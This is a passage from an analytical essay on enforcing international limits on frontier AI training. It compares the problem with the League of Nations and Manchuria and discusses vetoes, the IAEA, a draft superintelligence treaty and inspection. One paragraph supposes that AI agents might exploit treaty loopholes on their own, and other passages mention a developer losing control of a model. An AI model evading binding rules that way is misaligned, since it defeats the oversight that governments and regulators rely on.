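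Furman cautions that his is only one model, and a sudden halt could do damage that it does not include. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American shares since late 2022. Van Nieuwerburgh also shows that the biggest builders can no longer pay for their data centres out of income and are turning to leases and debt, some of it hard for outsiders to see. If an agreement made half-built data centres worthless, lenders would share the losses. Negotiators could reduce the economic damage by limiting only the training of more capable systems and letting companies continue to sell access to existing ones.

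Governments would probably worry more about losing the gains they expected from AI than about this year's growth. A minister who believes that AI will determine which countries are rich and powerful in ten years will not be reassured by an estimate that a limit would cost 0.6 per cent of GDP. Nobody in London or Washington believed that trade with Japan mattered that much.

### Retaliation with rare earths

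China could also retaliate against economic pressure by withholding exports, which would hardly have worked for Japan with silk. Chinese plants refine about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, aircraft, weapons and factory machinery.

China showed in 2025 how it could use this position. On 4 April, after a sharp rise in American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Within weeks, some car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan had to pause production for lack of parts. On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklist. On 9 October China announced much wider controls, covering five more rare earths, some goods that foreign firms made with Chinese materials, and sales for use in advanced chips.

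Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to a truce on 30 October 2025. China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026, and the United States suspended its new ownership rule for a year. The Chinese suspension did not cover the licensing system of April 2025. The American rule on remote access took effect nine days after the Chinese suspension was due to end. China has already drafted the wider controls and could apply them at short notice, whether or not the two governments extend the truce.

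In the truce, the United States temporarily gave up an export control in a bargain with the country it was trying to restrict. The truce also covered tariffs and other matters, so it does not prove that rare earths alone forced the concession. But any coalition that cut off China's supply of chips would have to expect China to restrict rare earths in return, and this would hurt some members more than others. A country with a large car industry and no rare earth mines might abandon the embargo long before the United States did. Economic cost was a secondary reason the League did not sanction Japan, but it could be a leading one in a dispute with China.

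### If China stayed outside

An agreement without China could rely on the American controls, which are stronger than anything the League had, but they would have to work much better than they do now. If the members stopped at an agreed level while China carried on, a Chinese developer about three months behind could catch up in about three months at its present speed. It might take longer without newer American models to learn from, and the November rule may slow it further. Even so, the members would soon have to choose between much harsher measures and giving up their own restraint.

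Dodge and Hochberg think this would happen even if China signed. They argue that American courts and officials would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. China is behind, so it would gain from any rule that held everyone else back. They also think verification is nearly impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief and a cyberattack. They want the United States to move as fast as it can and to deny its rivals chips, software and expertise without asking for their agreement.

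Their article cites Philip Noel-Baker, the League campaigner who believed that firmness could have stopped Japan in Manchuria. They use his later work on disarmament as evidence that nobody punished Germany's violations, but dismiss as nonsense his belief that common interests bind all nations into one society.

Their strongest point is that a badly policed limit would disadvantage the countries that obeyed it. But their proposal depends on the United States tracking advanced chips worldwide, including those already sold. A government that could do this well enough to deny chips to China could also use the information to check whether a signatory was training a forbidden system. That might not be enough, because leaks that a policy of denial can survive might defeat a ban. Hendrycks and colleagues object, on different grounds, that China would not wait quietly for an American dash for superintelligence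 to succeed.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that no one would gain from staying outside a ban, because superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who built it. In its account, a government that understood the danger would want to join. If one did not, a coalition of major powers could warn it that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, and use force as a last resort. On this view, a limit disadvantages the United States only if superintelligence can be controlled. The essay concedes that leaders may not come to agree with it about the danger, though most of its case depends on their agreement.

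Others think a partial agreement would fail for lack of information and consent. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and withhold them from adversaries. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, replies that inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, and that countries are unlikely to comply with rules they had no part in making. He prefers institutions modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which rivals joined as well as friends. He admits this is hard, noting that in 2001 the United States itself rejected a draft system for verifying the ban on biological weapons.

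### If the United States stayed outside

American absence would damage an agreement on AI more than it damaged the League's options in 1931–33. If China were developing frontier AI and the United States kept selling it chips, other states could do little to restrain it, just as a League embargo would have left Japan free to buy American oil and cotton. The Netherlands could still refuse to sell chipmaking machines, but that would restrict China's future chip production without stopping its existing data centres.

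The United States might also be the country building the AI that others want to restrain. Leicht writes that most international agreements would be "a farce" without it, because American companies build most frontier models and the country controls much of the supply of compute. It has little reason to join, since it can regulate its own companies without help and wants few concessions on AI from other governments. Leicht expects middle powers to avoid even a Chinese-led agreement for fear of losing access to American chips and models. He thinks governments are more likely to reach narrow agreements after a crisis than a general one beforehand.

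In theory, a few American allies could put pressure on the United States. Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips, South Korea makes most of the advanced memory used with them, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. But ASML's machines rely on American technology, and all three countries depend on the United States for their defence, so they would risk their security by enforcing a rule against it. American companies also already have enough chips to continue developing AI for some time if supplies stopped.

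China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports or attempt sabotage, but if it went further it would face a nuclear-armed opponent. The League in 1932 did not face an offender that was also the main source of the goods an embargo would need to stop.

The American government is much better placed to restrain American developers. Dodge and Hochberg recount that in June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter demanding that it treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and that the company withdrew them from public release. The models returned on 1 July. The letter was vague, and Dodge and Hochberg doubt that any advanced model could meet the standard it implied. Still, it led to the models' withdrawal within days, which no foreign government could have achieved by withholding chips.

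## Vetoes, complainants and doubt about the offence in restraining frontier AI

Before other states could penalise a great power for building forbidden AI, someone would have to accuse it, and enough governments would have to agree that it had broken a rule. In 1931 Japan could vote on its own case, China was slow to press its complaint, and the other governments doubted for months how far Japan was in the wrong. All three problems could recur in a dispute over frontier AI. Treaty drafters can do more about the first than about the other two.

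### The accused state's vote in the Security Council

A government with a complaint against a great power would probably think first of the United Nations Security Council. The Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a decision needs nine votes, and a permanent member can veto any non-procedural decision by voting against it.

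The one exception is that a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes under Chapter VI of the Charter, which deals with peaceful settlement. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) explains that this duty applies to permanent and elected members alike, but does not affect the veto under Chapter VII, which deals with enforcement. A permanent member might therefore have to abstain from a vote urging it to negotiate, but could then veto an order to cut off its trade.

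Under the League Covenant, any accused state could block a resolution under Article 11 but not a report under Article 15, and sanctions needed no vote. The UN Charter let the Security Council order every member state to impose sanctions, which no League body could do, but it also let each of the five permanent members veto such an order against itself or a friendly state.

Governments have not always insisted on the duty to abstain. On 15 March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution declaring that the next day's referendum in Crimea, which Russian forces had taken from Ukraine, could have no validity. Sievers and Daws, in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*, place the draft under Chapter VI, where the duty applies, because it urged dialogue and mediation. Yet nobody at the meeting said Russia had to abstain. Ukraine later called it "a disgrace" that members ignored the rule.

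*Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council* (Kato, 2025) re-examines the rule in light of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Security Council Report (2026) lists its revival among possible responses to the veto. Reviving the rule would make it easier to condemn a permanent member, as the League condemned Japan in 1933, but permanent members could still veto sanctions.

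Governments can impose sanctions without the Security Council, as the United States, the European Union and several allies did against Russia in 2022. But without a binding order, other countries were free to keep buying Russian oil, and many did. A veto is therefore more likely to leave an embargo incomplete than to prevent it.

### Majority voting at the atomic energy agency

People who propose an international body for AI often take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and a board of 35 governments considers their findings. Under the agency's statute, each board member has one vote and most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, so an accused state on the board can vote against a finding but cannot veto it.

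The board's own penalties are mild. It can suspend the agency's assistance and ask for the return of equipment and materials. The full membership can suspend a persistent offender's rights by a two-thirds vote. The board must report the case to the Security Council for anything stronger.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy 2026) reports that the board did not refer the case to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and Murphy thought the Security Council was unlikely to act because both are Iran's allies and hold vetoes. Majority voting had allowed the board to make a finding that two great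 powers opposed, but they could still veto the penalty.

The agency has never handled a non-compliance case against one of the five permanent members. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases up to June 2022, all involving other states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the five as nuclear powers and requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept these inspections. An agreement on frontier AI would need to bind the United States and China above all, so the agency's record is a poor guide to how well majority voting would restrain them.

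### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations a chip performs) and would require approval for those above 10²². Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

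An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would run the agreement. It could act only if its members agreed, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. A complaint would go through up to four steps:

1. Any party may raise a concern about another. The accused must acknowledge it within 36 hours and answer it within five days.
2. If the answer does not settle the matter, the complainant may ask the Executive Council to judge the case or to order a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site.
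3. If the Executive Council agrees to an inspection, the accused must admit the inspectors within 24 hours.
4. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it may demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

Protective Actions include sabotage by hackers, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Under Article XII, any party may take them when there is "credible evidence" that a state is building, or is about to build, superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits. Except in emergencies, the acting party should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

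No article requires an accused member of the Executive Council to stand aside, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory and any finding against itself, much as Japan blocked the deadline of October 1931. The other parties could still act without a finding, because each could judge the evidence for itself, as League members could under the Assembly's resolution of 1921. The agreement would depend mainly on the two superpowers watching and threatening each other, so Scher and colleagues give each its own verification programme and full access to the technical body's information.

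The two vetoes would make it easier to block training that a developer declared in advance, because a run between the two limits would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The agreement would thus be stricter on developers who asked for permission than on a secret project in one of the two leading countries.

| Rules | Can the accused block a finding? | Who decides on penalties? |
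|---|---|---|
| League Covenant | Yes under Article 11, no under Article 15 | Each member |
| Security Council | Only a permanent member, which should abstain on peaceful settlement | The Security Council, subject to the veto |
| IAEA board | No | The board for mild measures, the Security Council for the rest |
| Draft AI agreement | Only the United States or China | The Executive Council, or any party with "credible evidence" |

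States outside the agreement would fare worse than members. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, and could take Protective Actions against them. Under the Covenant, the League first had to invite a non-member in a dispute to accept a member's obligations. Whether or not it accepted, Article 16 applied only if it then resorted to war. The draft lets members act without first inviting the outsider or waiting for it to attack. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters.

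A treaty does not normally bind states that have not signed it, so Scher and colleagues base the use of force on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and few lawyers would describe training a model as one. A state attacked for training a model would almost certainly claim the same right.

### A permanent member accused of a forbidden run

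Suppose China has joined the agreement and American intelligence detects a secret training run in a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s. The run would use 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit. It would take about twelve days at the speed per chip that Scher and colleagues assume for 16 H100s.

The United States complains on the first day. China takes the full five days it has to answer, then says the data centre is running an existing model for hospitals. The United States asks for a challenge inspection. If China agreed at once, inspectors could be inside on about the sixth day, with the run half finished. But China refuses, and the Executive Council cannot order an inspection without its consent.

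Washington then turns to the Security Council. If Washington proposes a resolution under Chapter VI urging China to admit inspectors, China should abstain as a party to the dispute. But China might deny that there is a dispute, and members that value good relations with it could let it vote, as they let Russia vote in 2014. Russia could also veto the resolution on China's behalf. If Washington proposes sanctions under Chapter VII, China can lawfully veto them itself.

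A board with the IAEA's voting rules could find China in breach within days, over China's objections. The board would then refer the case to the Security Council, where China would veto any penalty. By the twelfth day the model would exist, and the United States would have the same choices as on the first day: withhold chips, organise sanctions with its allies, attempt sabotage or threaten a strike. A finding might help the United States recruit allies, as the finding against Italy did in 1935. If China accused the United States, it would face the same obstacles and have fewer means of pressure.

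If the accused had to stand aside on an Executive Council of two, its rival would become the only judge, so the rule would make sense only with more members, which the draft allows. Great powers have also resisted giving up their vetoes over such matters. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, with no veto to protect a state that broke the rules. The Soviet Union, which could expect to be outvoted, rejected the plan.

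### Who would complain?

China lost cities to a foreign army in 1931, yet it took four months to move beyond an appeal for conciliation. A training run might have no identifiable victim when it happens. The harm might come a year later, when criminals use the model for an attack, its developer loses control of it, or a rival is at a military disadvantage. By then, copies of the model might exist in many other places.

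Few governments could detect a secret training run on their own. The draft offers protection and asylum to whistleblowers, who could be engineers on the project, but most countries would depend on American or Chinese intelligence. They would also have reason to keep quiet, because accusing the United States or China could make it harder for them to buy chips afterwards. The technical body would have to authorise chip sales, and either power could veto its decisions.

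The most likely complainant is therefore the other superpower. It could do far more about its complaint than China could in 1931, but other governments would suspect it of trying to hold back a competitor. It might also drop the complaint in return for something else, just as the United States suspended an export rule in October 2025 as part of a truce with China.

Supporters of a ban reply that superintelligence would endanger every country, so every country would have cause to complain. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* notes that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know nobody would win a nuclear war, and predicts that a similar fear would make governments enforce a ban.

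Article 11 of the Covenant similarly declared any war or threat of war "a matter of concern to the whole League", whether or not it directly affected a given member. Any government could have raised the seizure of Mukden under this article, but China made the appeal. However, no League government thought that the loss of Manchuria would kill its own citizens. A government that believed a training run would kill its citizens would have a much stronger reason to act than Britain had in 1932.

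The argument works only if governments hold that belief firmly. The essay describes a leader who sees a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and concedes that such a leader might go ahead. Other governments with the same estimate might object to the project but leave others to confront a nuclear power.

### When a breach does not look like an offence

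Japan said its troops were protecting a railway and Japanese residents, and the League's Council put off judgement while a commission examined the claim. A state accused of forbidden training could say it was building a medical model, or needed better AI to defend its networks against hackers. It could also accuse its rival of running a secret project.

A great power might also argue that the AI its companies train at home is a domestic matter. Article 15 of the Covenant allowed for this kind of argument. The Council could make no recommendation if it found that a dispute arose from a matter solely within one party's domestic jurisdiction.

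Scher and colleagues try to prevent arguments about purpose by making intention irrelevant. In their draft, any unauthorised run over the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". In 1927, by contrast, the League's Secretary-General had made a state of war depend on intention. Under a rule like the draft's, Japan could not have avoided Article 16 by calling its campaign a police measure.

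But governments can agree that a state has broken a rule without thinking the breach serious. The proposed limit is lower than what many developers have already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models exceeded the limit by mid-2025. A state caught training at 2×10²⁴ FLOP could say its model was no more dangerous than ones already in use worldwide. Many governments would probably accept this, or at least think the breach not worth a crisis. In 1933 Austen Chamberlain thought Japan had broken three treaties but still opposed a blockade.

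Setting the limit low makes sense because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the limit could match one that would need 27 times as much computation today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, but these rules are much vaguer. They cover work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence and leave medical and other specialised research free. The technical body could also exempt some medical projects and safety tests from the limit on training. A government with good lawyers could defend a great deal of research under these provisions.

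*Treaty-Following AI* warns that AI agents might also exploit loopholes in a treaty, with or without orders from their governments. It proposes building agents to refuse any instruction that would break a designated treaty. This could help with agents that a government deploys openly, but a government set on training a forbidden model could use agents without this restriction.

Experts also disagree about the danger itself. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A government that wanted to avoid a confrontation could cite the majority, who put the chance lower. The Lytton commissioners could settle most of the disputed facts about Manchuria by going there, but inspecting data centres would not settle this disagreement.

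An AI agreement could at least count uncertainty against the accused state. In June 2025 the IAEA board resolved that the agency's inability to confirm that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful itself raised questions for the Security Council, according to the UK government (2025). Under a similar rule, a state that kept inspectors out would strengthen the case against itself, whereas Japan gained time from the League's uncertainty. Governments can still hesitate after adopting such a finding, as they did during the long wait before the board reported Iran to the Council.

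### What inspectors could find out

Inspectors could work much faster than the Lytton Commission, which entered Manchuria seven months after the explosion. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate large data centres in days or weeks. Those with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. The draft allows countries 120 days to register their clusters and move them into declared facilities.

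Inspectors at a declared site could measure power use, install cameras and rerun samples of the work the operator had reported. They could also allow only slow connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Reliable monitoring devices inside the chips may be two to five years away.

It is much harder to establish what a finished model is being used for, including whether it is helping to design a more powerful one. Scher and colleagues considered this less urgent because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. That assumption has become much less reliable as models have improved.

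Military data centres are another weak point. The draft allows less physical access to sensitive sites, since no defence ministry would want foreign inspectors inside them. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a general trade-off between transparency and security: monitoring that reassures a rival may also reveal secrets to it. A state that wanted to hide a forbidden run would have good reason to put it in a military facility and call it defensive.

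### Abuse by enforcers and weak regulators at home

Critics of such treaties also fear the governments that would enforce them. Under Article XII a government could bomb a data centre without waiting for inspectors to confirm its evidence. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that inspectors had not found and that turned out not to exist. Scher and colleagues forbid Protective Actions for conquest or regime change and provide for a review afterwards. But if the United States or China had carried out the attack, it could block any finding against itself. Japan called its operations self-defence, and a treaty that let each government use force based on its own judgement of a distant danger would make such claims easier to defend.

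Governments could also misuse the agreement against their own citizens. Scher and colleagues admit that central control of chips and the tracking of researchers could serve authoritarian ends. They answer that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence, and they suggest narrow legal powers and more transparency as safeguards. Their answer is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, people would live under surveillance for a long time before they saw any benefit.

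National regulators would do much of the daily work of finding chips, tracking researchers and punishing violations. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, and local officials have strong reasons to protect companies that bring investment. During China's campaign for cleaner air after 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. American regulators would face rich companies that could fight them in court and lobby Congress.

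A developer could therefore break the limit while its government was trying to enforce it, much as the Kwantung Army acted without orders from Tokyo. The draft makes each state responsible for everything within its jurisdiction. But in 1931 Stimson held back partly because he thought foreign pressure would weaken Shidehara against the army. Foreign governments might be just as reluctant to punish Beijing or Washington if they thought that government was about to bring its developers under control.
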